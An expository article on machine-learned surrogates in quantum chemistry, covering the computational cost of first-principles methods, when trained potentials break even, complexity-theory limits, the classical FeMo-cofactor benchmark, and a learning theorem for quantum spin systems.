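# Machine-learned quantum chemistry and the cost of computing matter from first principles

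## Why first-principles chemistry is expensive and what a surrogate replaces

Quantum chemistry uses quantum mechanics to compute how molecules and materials behave, such as how strongly their atoms bind or how fast they react. A calculation is first-principles, or ab initio, if it starts from the equations of quantum mechanics and isn't fitted to measurements of the system being studied. Such calculations can take a great deal of computing time. Over the last two decades, researchers have trained neural networks, called surrogates, to reproduce the results of these calculations, often in a small fraction of the time per calculation. But training a surrogate usually requires running many first-principles calculations first, so it isn't obvious how much computing time surrogates save overall.

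### The equation and the energy surface

First-principles chemistry starts from the electronic Schrödinger equation, HΨ = EΨ. The Hamiltonian, H, adds up the kinetic energy of the electrons and the electrical potential energy of the electrons and nuclei. The wavefunction, Ψ, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons, and E is the energy. To write down the equation for a molecule, a chemist needs only the positions and charges of the nuclei and the number of electrons.

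Even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron. Chemists therefore hold the nuclei still, solve for the electrons, then shift the nuclei and solve again (the Born-Oppenheimer approximation). The energy at each arrangement of the nuclei forms the potential energy surface. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, treats this surface as central to the subject. Its low points are the stable shapes of a molecule, and the passes between them, the transition states, govern reaction rates. Its slope gives the force on each nucleus. Molecular dynamics uses these forces and Newton's laws to move the atoms forward in tiny time steps.

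In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations too complicated to solve, and both claims have held up well.

First-principles chemistry is difficult partly because it demands high accuracy. A carbon atom has a total electronic energy of about 37.8 hartree (the atomic unit of energy, about 627 kcal/mol), whereas the energy of a carbon–hydrogen bond is only 0.16 hartree (Whitfield, Love and Aspuru-Guzik, 2012, *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure*). The usual target, called chemical accuracy, is an error of at most 1 kcal/mol, or about 43 meV, in an energy difference. That is one per cent of the bond energy and roughly one part in 24,000 of the atom's total electronic energy. At room temperature, even a 1 kcal/mol error in the height of a reaction barrier changes the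 predicted rate about fivefold.

### The exponential wall

The other part is the size of Ψ. Walter Kohn gave a rough estimate of it in his *Nobel Lecture* (1999). If describing Ψ takes p numbers for each variable, then a system of n electrons, which has 3n coordinates, takes p³ⁿ numbers. For the hydrogen molecule, with two electrons and some symmetry, this is at most about 100,000, which is manageable. For 100 electrons and a p of only 3, it is 3³⁰⁰, which Kohn rounded to 10¹⁵⁰ while warning that only the logarithm should be taken seriously. He called this the exponential wall.

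In practice, chemists face this limit in a slightly different form. They choose a finite set of one-electron functions, called orbitals, and consider every way of distributing the electrons among them. Each arrangement is a Slater determinant. A full configuration interaction calculation finds the best weighted combination of all the determinants, which gives the exact answer for the chosen set of orbitals. With m orbitals, a spin-up electrons and b spin-down electrons, there are C(m, a) × C(m, b) determinants, where C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a things out of m.

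Propane has eleven atoms and 26 electrons. In the smallest sensible basis set, which has 23 orbitals, it has C(23, 13)², or 1.3 × 10¹², determinants. A full calculation of this size took 113.6 hours on 256 computer nodes, according to Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024) in *Go Green*. Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) then raised the record to 10¹⁵ determinants with a calculation on a single magnesium atom, described in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*. It ran for 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes and needed 457 terabytes of memory even after compression.

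Finer sets of orbitals greatly increase the number of determinants. *Sparse Configuration Interaction for the Electronic Schrödinger Equation Revisited* (2026) uses the same very fine set for each molecule and lists about 10¹¹ determinants for the hydrogen molecule, 10²¹ for lithium hydride, 10³¹ for beryllium hydride and 10⁵⁰ for water. The number grows by a factor of about 100,000 with each extra electron.

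The count overstates the difficulty, at least for a molecule like propane. Loos and colleagues redid the propane calculation with a method that keeps only the determinants that contribute noticeably to the energy. Using 16 million determinants, about one in 80,000, and a final extrapolation, they came within a millionth of a hartree of the exact answer in a little over three hours on one node. The number of determinants therefore limits brute-force calculation, and the practical question is how often a cleverer method is accurate enough. Complexity theorists have proved that general versions of the problem are hard even for quantum computers, but those proofs concern the worst case and don't show that a particular molecule such as propane is hard.

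### Cheaper approximations and what doubling does to them

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids the wavefunction and works with the electron density ρ, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn showed in 1964 that the density of the lowest-energy state is enough, in principle, to fix the energy. In the version that everyone uses, due to Kohn and Lu Sham, the energy has four parts:

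E[ρ] = Tₛ[ρ] + Vₙₑ[ρ] + J[ρ] + Eₓc[ρ]

Density functional theory splits the energy of the electrons into four terms: the kinetic energy of imaginary non-interacting electrons with the same density, the attraction to the nuclei, the classical repulsion among the electrons, and a remainder called the exchange-correlation functional, Eₓc. Programs can compute the first three efficiently. Nobody has a usable exact form for Eₓc, so chemists choose from more than 400 approximations. The theory is exact on paper, but Sargsyan and Hsu (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, that the hard part of the many-electron problem reappears inside Eₓc.

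DFT's advantage is speed. Its computing time grows at least as the third power of the system's size, which *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) attributes to keeping the orbitals mutually orthogonal and diagonalising a matrix. Some functionals raise the power to four or five. In *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, Husistein and Reiher (2026) quote a figure that DFT accounts for more than 90% of all quantum-chemical calculations. They also call practical DFT semi-empirical and stress that users have no setting they can adjust to bring a DFT result steadily closer to the truth, a weakness that matters a good deal for training data.

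Coupled cluster theory can be made more accurate step by step. It starts from one Slater determinant and adds corrections in which one electron, then two, then three jump to empty orbitals. The standard version, CCSD(T), treats single and double jumps fully and triple jumps approximately, and the computation it requires grows as the seventh power of system size. For propane in the small orbital set, it ran in seconds and missed the exact energy by 0.41 thousandths of a hartree, about a quarter of a kcal/mol. Chan judges that CCSD(T) approaches chemical accuracy for energy differences as long as the electrons are not too strongly correlated. Strong correlation means that no single determinant describes the electrons even roughly, as happens in many breaking bonds and metal clusters. CCSD(T) can become unreliable in these cases, and the computation grows exponentially as corrections for more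 simultaneous jumps are added.

Doubling a molecule makes the differences concrete. For full configuration interaction, the table counts only determinants and starts from propane in its 23 orbitals.

| Method | Growth with size | After one doubling | After three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | third power | 8 times | 512 times |
| CCSD(T) | seventh power | 128 times | about 2 million times |
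| Full configuration interaction | exponential | about 2 × 10¹³ times | about 10⁹⁵ times |

Faster hardware hardly helps with full configuration interaction, the last row of the table. A computer a thousand times more powerful can handle a system ten times larger with DFT and 2.7 times larger with CCSD(T), but only about six more electrons with full configuration interaction.

The full configuration interaction row is odd, though, because "doubled propane" can mean two propane molecules far apart, and the energy of that pair is exactly twice the energy of one. The count is enormous because it includes every combination of a state of the left molecule with a state of the right one, even though the two don't interact. Coupled cluster's mathematical form handles independent parts correctly without listing these combinations. Much of what works in quantum chemistry exploits this kind of locality,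 and so do nearly all of the learned models.

### Where learning can enter

A neural network can take over the job at three points: the wavefunction, the functional or the energy surface.

A network can represent Ψ itself. Quantum mechanics guarantees that any trial wavefunction has an energy at or above the true lowest energy, so a computer can train the network by adjusting it until the energy stops falling. Because the equation supplies the training signal, no one needs to prepare solved examples. But the calculation itself is demanding. The computer estimates the energy by random sampling, and Chan notes that holding the statistical error fixed as the system grows adds a factor of the size squared to the computing time. A network trained this way for one molecule also doesn't automatically work for another.

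A network can also stand in for Eₓc. The exact functional is universal, so one good network could serve all of chemistry. *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026) explains that only the pull of the nuclei differs from one system to another, and the rest of the functional is the same for all of them. Each use is still a DFT calculation, so functionals of this kind improve DFT's accuracy without making it faster. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), for example, introduced a learned functional called Skala, which aims to be more accurate than ordinary DFT while keeping its cubic scaling.

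The most drastic option is to skip the electrons and learn the potential energy surface directly, from the positions of the atoms to the energy and forces. The result is a machine-learned potential. Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello set the pattern in 2007 by writing the total energy as a sum of contributions from single atoms, each depending only on the neighbours within a cutoff distance:

E = E₁(neighbours of atom 1) + E₂(neighbours of atom 2) + …

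A neural network computes each term from a description of the neighbourhood that stays the same if one rotates the molecule or swaps identical atoms. Doubling the number of atoms doubles the number of terms, and therefore the computing time. The weakness is that the neighbourhood ends at a cutoff, typically 5 to 18 ångströms in current models. Many designs extend their reach somewhat by passing information from neighbour to neighbour, but electrical forces act over longer distances, and most general-purpose potentials leave out the long-range part.

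To get a feel for the speeds, Husistein and Reiher timed single steps of a shape optimisation for naphthalene, a molecule of 18 atoms, on four cores of a desktop processor. DFT took 29.3 seconds. Nine machine-learned potentials took between 0.03 and 0.47 seconds, so they were some 60 to 1,000 times faster, and a graphics card brought the best of them down to 9 milliseconds. (A classical force field, which uses simple hand-written formulas and is much cruder, took 0.15 milliseconds.)

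In Chan's example, computing how tightly a drug binds to a protein takes around 100 nanoseconds of simulated motion even on optimistic assumptions, or about 10⁸ evaluations of the energy and forces. These would take 93 years at the DFT speed for naphthalene and eleven days at 9 milliseconds each. Eleven days is still longer than the one-day turnaround that Chan takes as realistic, and a protein is far bigger than naphthalene.

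A machine-learned potential also differs from DFT in that its speed doesn't depend on the quality of its training examples. Miret, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough*, see this as perhaps the approach's strongest advantage. A network that imitates CCSD(T), or even full configuration interaction, can run as fast as one that imitates DFT, because all the extra computation goes into preparing the training examples.

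### When a surrogate breaks even

An expensive calculation whose result serves to train or test a cheaper model is a reference calculation, and the energy or forces that it attaches to one arrangement of atoms is a label. Suppose that training a surrogate takes N labels at a cost of c each, plus a cost T for the training itself, and that each later use costs s. After u uses the total bill is Nc + T + us. Doing everything by direct calculation would have cost uc. The two are equal when

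u = (Nc + T) / (c − s)

and beyond that point the surrogate is cheaper. Paying a large cost once and spreading it over many later uses is called amortisation.

In practice, the formula simplifies to u ≈ N. In the naphthalene timings, s was less than 2% of c, so c − s is nearly c. T is often small as well. In *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), DFT labels took about 95% of the total compute for training. As a rule of thumb, a surrogate starts to save compute overall once people have used it about as many times as it has labels.

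A potential for magnesium shows how quickly that can happen. *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) reports 4,330 labels on cells of 16 atoms, at 70 processor-hours each, and 3,900 labels on cells of 8 atoms, at 13.5 hours each. The labels took about 350,000 processor-hours in total, and fitting the model took very little by comparison. The same processor time would cover about 5,000 direct calculations on 16 atoms, so the potential breaks even after about 5,000 uses. A molecular dynamics run usually advances by about a femtosecond per step, so it would reach that point after 5 picoseconds of simulated time. Larger cells would reach it sooner, because each direct calculation takes longer while the time needed to produce the labels stays the same.

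A universal potential, meant to work for most elements and kinds of matter without retraining, takes much more computation to build. The model UMA was trained on half a billion structures from the molecular collection OMol25 and four other datasets. If each label took as much computation as the calculation that each later use replaces, UMA would have saved as much computation as its labels took after half a billion uses. Five of Chan's drug-binding simulations would use it that many times.

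The formula omits the DFT calculations used to test the finished model, which *Accurate and efficient machine learning interatomic potentials for finite temperature modeling* (2025) counts separately, even though the model is supposed to make such calculations unnecessary. The value of c also depends on the DFT settings. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) finds that less precise settings, which take less compute, can produce good enough labels if training weights energies and forces suitably. Most seriously, the formula treats an answer from the surrogate as equal in value to one from the reference calculation, although the surrogate's answer may be worthless for atoms unlike anything in the training set.

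Since u ≈ N, the break-even point barely depends on c. A surrogate breaks even after about N uses whether each label took a minute or a year to compute. But c does affect whether the total computation for the labels, Nc, is feasible. Ten thousand labels like the full calculation on propane would have kept those 256 nodes busy for 130 years. If the labels can't be computed at all, the break-even estimate doesn't apply.

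Sargsyan and Hsu describe the same tradeoff in computer science terms, as using more memory to save time. Full configuration interaction uses no stored knowledge of chemistry and computes everything afresh for each molecule, while a trained network stores knowledge in its weights. Complexity theorists call this kind of precomputed help "advice" and by convention don't count the computation needed to produce it, but the break-even formula includes it as Nc + T.

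### Three things that "data" can mean

People often describe machine-learned chemistry as "data-driven", and the phrase runs together things that ought to stay apart.

Data can mean measurements, such as a heat of reaction from a calorimeter, or computed labels, such as a table of a million DFT energies. Anyone with the same program, the same settings and enough computer time could reproduce that table without measuring anything. Measurements can still affect the energies indirectly, because some functionals contain constants that their designers fitted to experiments.

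Data can also mean the choice of which atoms to compute. The equation applies to every arrangement of nuclei, but most are of no interest, so someone has to list the ones to compute. That list affects how well the trained model works. Husistein and Reiher report that early universal potentials, trained largely on the interiors of crystals, had trouble with the energies of surfaces. DFT programs can handle surfaces, but the training sets contained too few of them. A list can also include knowledge from the laboratory. A list of crystals that chemists have made records which combinations of elements form stable solids, even if every energy attached to it comes from a computer.

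People also use measurements to decide what to trust. Miret and colleagues describe a chain of checks in which researchers usually test machine-learned potentials against DFT, new density functionals against CCSD(T), and CCSD(T) against experiment. So even if a potential's training set contains no measurements, its credibility may still depend on measurements two or three steps back in the chain.

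Someone who knows the Schrödinger equation and owns a very large computer, but has never seen the result of an experiment, can produce labels. It is much less clear that they could tell which approximate method to use or which atoms are worth computing, or that they would have enough computing time for Nc in the strongly correlated substances where the faster methods fail. Whether machine learning avoids the heavy computation of working from first principles, or moves it into the training set, depends on whether they could do these things.

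## Whether chemistry is exponentially hard: the iron cluster of nitrogenase

Surrogates can avoid exponential computing time only if ordinary algorithms require it. The number of determinants grows exponentially, but the propane calculation showed that a good method can ignore nearly all of them. Suppose that ordinary algorithms could handle every molecule of interest in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the molecule's size. Machine learning would then make calculations much faster, perhaps by a very large factor, but it wouldn't make impossible ones possible. Chan and several colleagues doubt that the worst-case proofs of hardness describe real molecules, and much of the dispute now concerns one cluster of eight metal atoms.

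### What the hardness proofs establish

A problem belongs to the class NP if an ordinary computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. QMA is the quantum version, in which the proposed solution is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. A problem is QMA-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in QMA, and QMA-complete if it also belongs to QMA. Most researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve such problems in polynomial time.

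Alexei Kitaev connected these classes to physics. Take any quantum program that checks a solution. Kitaev showed how to design a set of interacting spins (two-state quantum magnets) whose lowest-energy state records the program's whole run, with a clock reading attached to each step:

Ψ = |ψ₀⟩|0⟩ + |ψ₁⟩|1⟩ + … + |ψ_T⟩|T⟩

Here ψₜ is the program's memory after t steps. Wrong starts, wrong steps and runs that end in rejection all add energy, so the lowest possible energy is small only if some solution passes the check. Anyone who could compute that energy accurately enough would know whether a solution exists.

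Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, extended the construction to electrons. They started from a hard version of the problem in which spins sit on a flat grid and each neighbouring pair interacts in its own way. Electrons on a regular grid have only one kind of coupling, so they used magnetic fields to build the others from it. Between two spins they placed a third and held it nearly fixed with a strong field. An excitation can still hop onto the middle spin from one side and off on the other, which effectively couples the outer two. If the original couplings have strength λ and the field has strength Δ, the new coupling has a strength of about λ²/Δ, so changing the field's strength adjusts it.

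The proof connects spins to electrons through the Hubbard model, a standard model in solid-state physics. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites of a grid with strength t, and putting two electrons on the same site raises the energy by U. With one electron per site and U much larger than t, the electrons mostly stay put and only their spins are free. Occasionally an electron hops to a neighbouring site and back, which couples the two spins with strength t²/U. Schuch and Verstraete also constructed an electrical potential in which real electrons follow this model, completing the reduction from an arbitrary QMA problem to a problem about electrons.

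For DFT, the result means that all the difficulty must lie in computing the universal functional. Given the functional, finding the lowest energy means minimising over densities, which in Schuch and Verstraete's formulation is a convex problem with a single valley that a computer can solve quickly. If someone found a fast way to compute the functional for every density, with an error that shrinks as a power of the number of electrons, an ordinary computer could solve every problem in QMA quickly. Schuch and Verstraete add that chemists usually need much less accuracy than this, and that DFT works well in practice.

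The proof also relies on magnetic fields that differ from site to site, because they are the only part of the system that varies from one encoded problem to another. Molecules in a flask are not exposed to such fields. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013), in *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, acknowledged that nobody had yet proved hardness for a purely electrical potential. *Intractability of Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis* (2022) proves, without the magnetic fields, that the problem is QMA-complete for a fixed number of electrons in a fixed set of orbitals. But its proof encodes the hard problem in the choice of orbitals, whereas chemists choose orbitals to describe a molecule well. Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*, cite a claimed proof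 that needs neither the fields nor specially chosen orbitals and derives the hardness from the arrangement of the nuclei alone. They point out that restricting the arrangements can change the difficulty a great deal.

Even a proof of that kind would concern only the worst arrangement, and there's good precedent for not worrying too much about worst cases. Whitfield and colleagues proved in the same chapter that finding the best possible set of orbitals in ordinary DFT, with an approximate functional, is NP-complete. Yet chemists run DFT calculations every day, starting from a guess assembled from single atoms. The calculation usually converges quickly to a sensible answer, though not one guaranteed to be the lowest in energy. A worst-case proof doesn't show how far such everyday calculations are from the hard cases, which the chapter calls the "distance from the wall".

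### Chan's conjecture and the argument from locality

Chan has tried to state what chemists' experience suggests instead. The "classical heuristic cost conjecture" puts the cost of computing a ground-state energy on an ordinary computer at

C = R × O(poly(L) poly(1/ε))

where L is the size of the system, ε is the error allowed in the total energy, and "poly" stands for some fixed power. R is the number of starting states that one has to try. Chan separates two sources of error here. A calculation can begin from a qualitatively wrong picture of the electrons, or it can begin from a decent picture and refine it too little. For a nitrogen molecule near its normal length, the usual single determinant is a good start. If one pulls the atoms apart it becomes a poor one, but a different determinant, with separate orbitals for spin-up and spin-down electrons, does much better. Trying both makes R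 equal to 2.

R can be much larger than that. Chan allows that in difficult cases the number of candidates may grow exponentially with L. The conjecture is that each candidate has a compact description that an ordinary computer can store and use, which leaves only the problem of searching among them. That would make chemistry NP-hard in the worst case instead of QMA-hard, but NP-hard problems are still thought to take exponential time in the worst case.

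The dependence on ε matters as much as the dependence on L, because a method can look polynomial simply because nobody has checked how its error behaves. Suppose a chemist cuts a long chain molecule into fragments and solves each one exactly. For fragments of a fixed length, the amount of computation grows only modestly with the length of the chain. But the errors come from the cuts, so halving the error per atom takes fragments twice as long, and doubling a fragment's length roughly squares the number of operations in full configuration interaction. The amount of computation is therefore exponential in 1/(error per atom). Since a fixed total error ε leaves only ε/L for each atom, it is also exponential in L.

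Chan's evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. For nitrogen and water near their normal shapes, the work required by coupled cluster grew roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error took four times the work. For nitrogen stretched to about twice its normal bond length, the power rose to about seven, so halving the error took 128 times the work, and an exponential curve fitted slightly better than a power law. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) followed a power law or better at every length. Simplified models of strongly correlated materials also gave power laws. Data were scarce for real materials that combine strong correlation with many small corrections, and Chan admits to "a certain degree of optimism" in extending the pattern to them. The question is open even for ordinary molecules, because nobody has established how coupled cluster's error scales with system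 size, as Leimkuhler and colleagues note.

Chan argues that refinement should take little computation because of locality, meaning that distant parts of a molecule barely affect each other. If each orbital is concentrated near one atom, the Hamiltonian H mostly connects nearby orbitals. Electrical repulsion falls off slowly, as 1/r, but in neutral matter the nuclei cancel most of its long-range effect. Applying the operator e^(−βH) to almost any starting state gives the ground state when β is very large. Since this operator is a function of H, the ground state ought to be local too.

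Chan says that this argument is "not rigorously right". The overlap between an arbitrary starting state and the ground state shrinks exponentially as the system grows, so β has to grow in proportion to L. In effect, H then acts about L times in succession, and each action can carry correlations a little further. Chan argues that a fixed, large β should still describe cold matter well enough, because β behaves like an inverse temperature and no experiment takes place at absolute zero. This reasoning fails if an exponentially large number of states lie just above the ground state, as happens in some quantum spin glasses, which are magnets with conflicting interactions. Chan considers these not typical of chemistry, partly because chemists don't yet control matter finely enough for such states to be important, but allows that this could change.

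Even where no quantum correlation exists, the best arrangement in one place can depend on choices made far away. Three magnets at the corners of a triangle can't all point opposite to one another, and in a large lattice of such triangles, finding the best compromise may require comparing arrangements of the whole lattice. Chan uses "strong locality" for the more demanding property that one can find the ground state region by region. Where that holds, computing time grows only linearly with the size of the system. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, where a local version of CCSD(T) took nearly linear time on hydrocarbon chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms. Its error per carbon stayed about constant on shorter chains, where measurements exist.

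### The FeMo-cofactor

Hydrocarbon chains are easy to compute, but people who expect quantum computers to transform chemistry usually point to a harder case, the enzyme nitrogenase. Bacteria use it to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, or FeMo-co, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfurs and a carbon. The better reason to study FeMo-co is that nobody fully understands how it works. Saving energy is a weaker reason, though it is often cited because the industrial Haber-Bosch process reportedly uses about 2% of the world's energy supply. By Chan's figures, the enzyme nominally requires about 24 gigajoules per ton of ammonia, against 26 for an efficient factory, and that excludes the energy the bacterium uses to build the enzyme.

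The ground-state energy of FeMo-co, the iron cluster of nitrogenase, has become a standard benchmark for quantum algorithms. The usual one, phase estimation, needs a starting state that resembles the true one. If S is the overlap between the two, the number of repetitions grows as 1/S². Lee and colleagues found that the best single determinant they could construct for FeMo-co had a weight, S², of only about 10⁻⁷, which implies about ten million repetitions. Better starting states exist, but someone has to find them, and a classical method that can do so may also be able to compute the energy. After examining a range of systems, they concluded that evidence for a general exponential quantum advantage had yet to be found. They didn't rule out smaller speedups, or exponential ones in particular cases.

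In January 2026, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the benchmark energy, computed on ordinary computers. Chan is the senior author of this paper and of the one by Lee and colleagues, so the conjecture and its best-known test come from the same group. The calculation used the model behind most of the quantum estimates, which has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. Spectroscopy indicates three more spin-up electrons than spin-down. With those numbers, the formula used earlier for propane gives about 4 × 10³⁵ determinants, 10²⁰ times as many as in the largest full configuration interaction calculation so far.

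Each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons with their spins aligned, so it behaves like a small magnet. In the low-energy states, three of the seven irons point opposite to the other four, and there are 35 ways to choose the three. The irons also differ in charge, and the extra electron on each Fe(II) ion can occupy any of five orbitals. Together, these choices give 78,750 candidate configurations. Zhai and colleagues argue that FeMo-co looked so hard because earlier calculations tried to describe all these configurations with one shared set of orbitals. When the important states are described separately, with different orbitals for spin-up and spin-down electrons, each is close to a single determinant. Using different orbitals for the two spins breaks a symmetry of the exact ground state, but Zhai and colleagues expect the resulting energy error to be below 1 kcal/mol.

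The next problem is ranking the candidates, which is R in Chan's formula. They ran a fast mean-field calculation from each of the 78,750 guesses and kept 24 solutions for each of the 35 spin patterns. They ranked those 840 using coupled cluster limited to single and double jumps, re-ranked the best of them with triple jumps included, and kept only three states for further calculation.

For the final energy they used two methods with different weaknesses. Coupled cluster works well when the true state is close to the starting determinant. DMRG writes the wavefunction as a chain of matrices and works well when distant parts of the chain share little entanglement. Its accuracy improves with the matrix size D, which they raised to 18,000. Neither method reached chemical accuracy on its own. The best DMRG energy was 8.76 kcal/mol above the estimated answer, and they extrapolated the rest from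 a series of smaller D. For coupled cluster, they could include quadruple jumps for at most 54 of the 76 orbitals, so they extrapolated there too. They then added a correction of 2.5 kcal/mol for larger jumps, scaled up from a compound with two iron atoms.

The two estimates, −22,140.4101 and −22,140.4111 hartree, differ by about 0.6 kcal/mol. Their average has a stated uncertainty of 0.31 kcal/mol. Since no theory guarantees the extrapolations, Zhai and colleagues also give a more cautious range of ±1.25 kcal/mol, slightly wider than chemical accuracy. The agreement is impressive, given that earlier DMRG work on the model had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol, but it is weaker evidence that the search found the right state. Both methods refined candidates from the same screening, and a calculation that starts in one spin pattern doesn't cross into another. Both could therefore have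 missed a lower state that wasn't among those candidates.

The calculations required a large but not extraordinary amount of computing. The last column of the table gives the time they would take on the Frontier supercomputer if every processor ran at full speed, which no real program achieves.

| Calculation | Processor-core hours | Ideal time on Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coupled cluster run with quadruple jumps | 40,000 | 1.9 seconds |
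| All DMRG runs for the extrapolation | 2.8 million | 46 seconds |
| Quadruple jumps in all 76 orbitals (estimated) | 890,000 | 21 seconds |
| DMRG to 1 kcal/mol without extrapolation (estimated) | 4.1 billion | 22.9 hours |

A recent estimate of the runtime on a quantum computer is 8.6 hours, assuming a good starting state. Classical calculations can help provide one. Zhai and colleagues found a determinant whose overlap with their best DMRG state was 0.45. This overlap isn't fully comparable with Lee and colleagues' tiny weight, because it counts overlap with a whole group of states within 1 kcal/mol of the lowest. It is unsettled whether a quantum or a classical computer would be cheaper. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) puts the break-even price for FeMo-co between $721 and $12,114 per hour of quantum computing, depending on how one extrapolates the classical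 results. Its reference price of $7,000 falls within that range.

Not all classical methods work well on these clusters. *Can phaseless auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with broken symmetry trials describe iron-sulfur clusters?* (2026) tests a random-sampling method on the same model. The method uses an approximate wavefunction as a guide, and a better guide should give a more accurate energy. But when the energy was computed in the standard way, guides that appeared better gave less accurate energies.

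### What one cluster leaves out

The benchmark is the total energy of a simplified model, which nobody can measure. With only 76 orbitals, the model omits most of the small correlations that involve higher orbitals. It also fixes the atoms in place and replaces most of the protein with a uniform medium. The cluster is in its resting state, with no nitrogen attached, whereas chemists want to know where nitrogen binds and how high the energy barriers are at each step of the reaction.

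Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of some of these omissions with less demanding calculations. They enlarged the model to 404 orbitals, and separately replaced the uniform medium with the average electric field from a 300-nanosecond simulation of the moving protein. The same three families of spin patterns stayed lowest in energy. But the method used for these tests can misorder states by about 5 kcal/mol, and the lowest two were only 1.6 kcal/mol apart. Even the best calculations, done on the smaller model, couldn't separate the lowest states. Zhai and colleagues narrowed the choice with an existing experiment on labelled iron atoms, which rules out one of the three families.

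Measurements also went into setting up the calculation. The positions of the atoms come from X-ray crystallography, and the cluster's charge and total spin come from spectroscopy. Given these inputs, the energy is still calculated from first principles.

### Why hardness doesn't settle how surrogates fare

FeMo-co was the most prominent candidate for a molecule beyond classical computers, but they have now solved its standard model to about the accuracy that the quantum estimates aimed for. This counts against the claim that eight metal atoms with many unpaired electrons are out of reach. One cluster of one size can't show how the required computation grows with size, and Lee and colleagues describe the P-cluster and FeMo-co as the largest iron–sulfur clusters found in nature. The hardness proofs concern that growth, but they cover families of systems designed to be difficult, so they are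 compatible with the FeMo-co result. Chan's conjecture also allows for searches that scale exponentially, and for polynomial scaling that is still impractical.

Sargsyan and Hsu use the QMA results to argue that chemistry must turn to machine learning, because neither faster hardware nor quantum computers will solve the general problem. But the proofs apply to neural networks too. A machine-learned potential takes time proportional to the number of atoms. If it gave accurate energies for a QMA-hard family of molecules, it would do what theorists believe no fast algorithm can do, unless its training data supplied help that it couldn't have computed for itself. A theorem on learning from data makes this exception precise. Local coupled cluster works because most molecules have exploitable structure, and surrogates presumably work for the same reason. A potential that adds up contributions from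 atomic neighbourhoods assumes something close to strong locality, so it would fail in a spin glass however good its labels were.

Computational hardness is also a poor guide to where surrogates fail. DFT calculations on FeMo-co give relative energies that depend heavily on the functional, and most of them miss one of the low-lying families of spin patterns. A potential trained on DFT labels would learn those errors, whatever the problem's computational complexity. Better labels are possible, but at 2.8 million core-hours each, ten thousand of benchmark quality would occupy a million processor cores for about three years, even for the stripped-down model. Zhai and colleagues suggest training on less demanding coupled cluster calculations instead, now that they know roughly which starting states to use. The training set would then include the 5 kcal/mol uncertainty in the ordering of states.

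## A theorem on what data adds to computation

*Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (Huang, Kueng and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simple learning rule can predict the properties of certain quantum systems in polynomial time if it has examples to learn from. It also proves that, without examples, no polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer can do as well unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The systems in the proof are grids of spins, not molecules.

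### The learning rule and its guarantee

The theorem concerns n spins on a grid, each interacting only with its near neighbours. The Hamiltonian H(x) depends smoothly on a vector x of m adjustable numbers, such as coupling strengths. The energy gap between the ground state and the next state must stay above a fixed constant for every x in the allowed range. This gap keeps the system inside one phase of matter, where the properties of the ground state change gradually with x. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how fast these properties can change.

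The quantity to predict, f(x), is an average measurement result in the ground state, such as the direction of one spin or the correlation between two neighbours. Someone picks N settings x₁, …, x_N at random and obtains the label f(x_ℓ) for each, from an experiment or a simulation. The prediction for a new setting is a weighted sum of the labels:

f̂(x) = (1/N) Σ κ(x, x_ℓ) f(x_ℓ)

κ(x, x_ℓ) = Σ cos(π k·(x − x_ℓ)), summed over all whole-number vectors k of length at most Λ

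The weight κ is large when x is close to x_ℓ, because all the cosines are then near 1. Farther away, they mostly cancel. In effect, the rule builds f from waves, omitting those that oscillate too quickly. H doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule uses no physics except the assumption that f is smooth.

Leaving out the fast waves causes a squared error that shrinks as 1/Λ², so a mean squared error of ε needs a Λ of about 1/√ε. Each remaining wave has a coefficient that the data must determine, so N grows with the number of waves. A whole-number vector of length Λ has at most Λ² nonzero entries, which makes the number of waves roughly m to the power Λ². The result is

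N = m^O(1/ε)

where O(1/ε) means "at most a constant times 1/ε". For a fixed error, both the number of examples and the computing time are polynomial in m, and the time grows at most linearly with the number of spins.

The problem is that ε is in the exponent. *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (Che, Gneiting and Nori, 2024) gives the bound as (B²/ε²)(2m + 1)^(1/ε²), where ε is now the error rather than its square and B limits the size of the measured quantity. In the table, B is 1, so the true answer lies between −1 and 1.

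| Error | Examples for 10 parameters | Examples for 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 0.33 | 7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.25 | 2 × 10²² | 10²⁷ |
| 0.1 | 10¹³⁴ | 10¹⁶³ |

At an error of 0.5, doubling the number of parameters requires about 15 times as many examples, and halving the error requires about 10¹⁶ times as many. The requirement in the last row is as impractical to meet as the calculations ruled out by Kohn's exponential wall.

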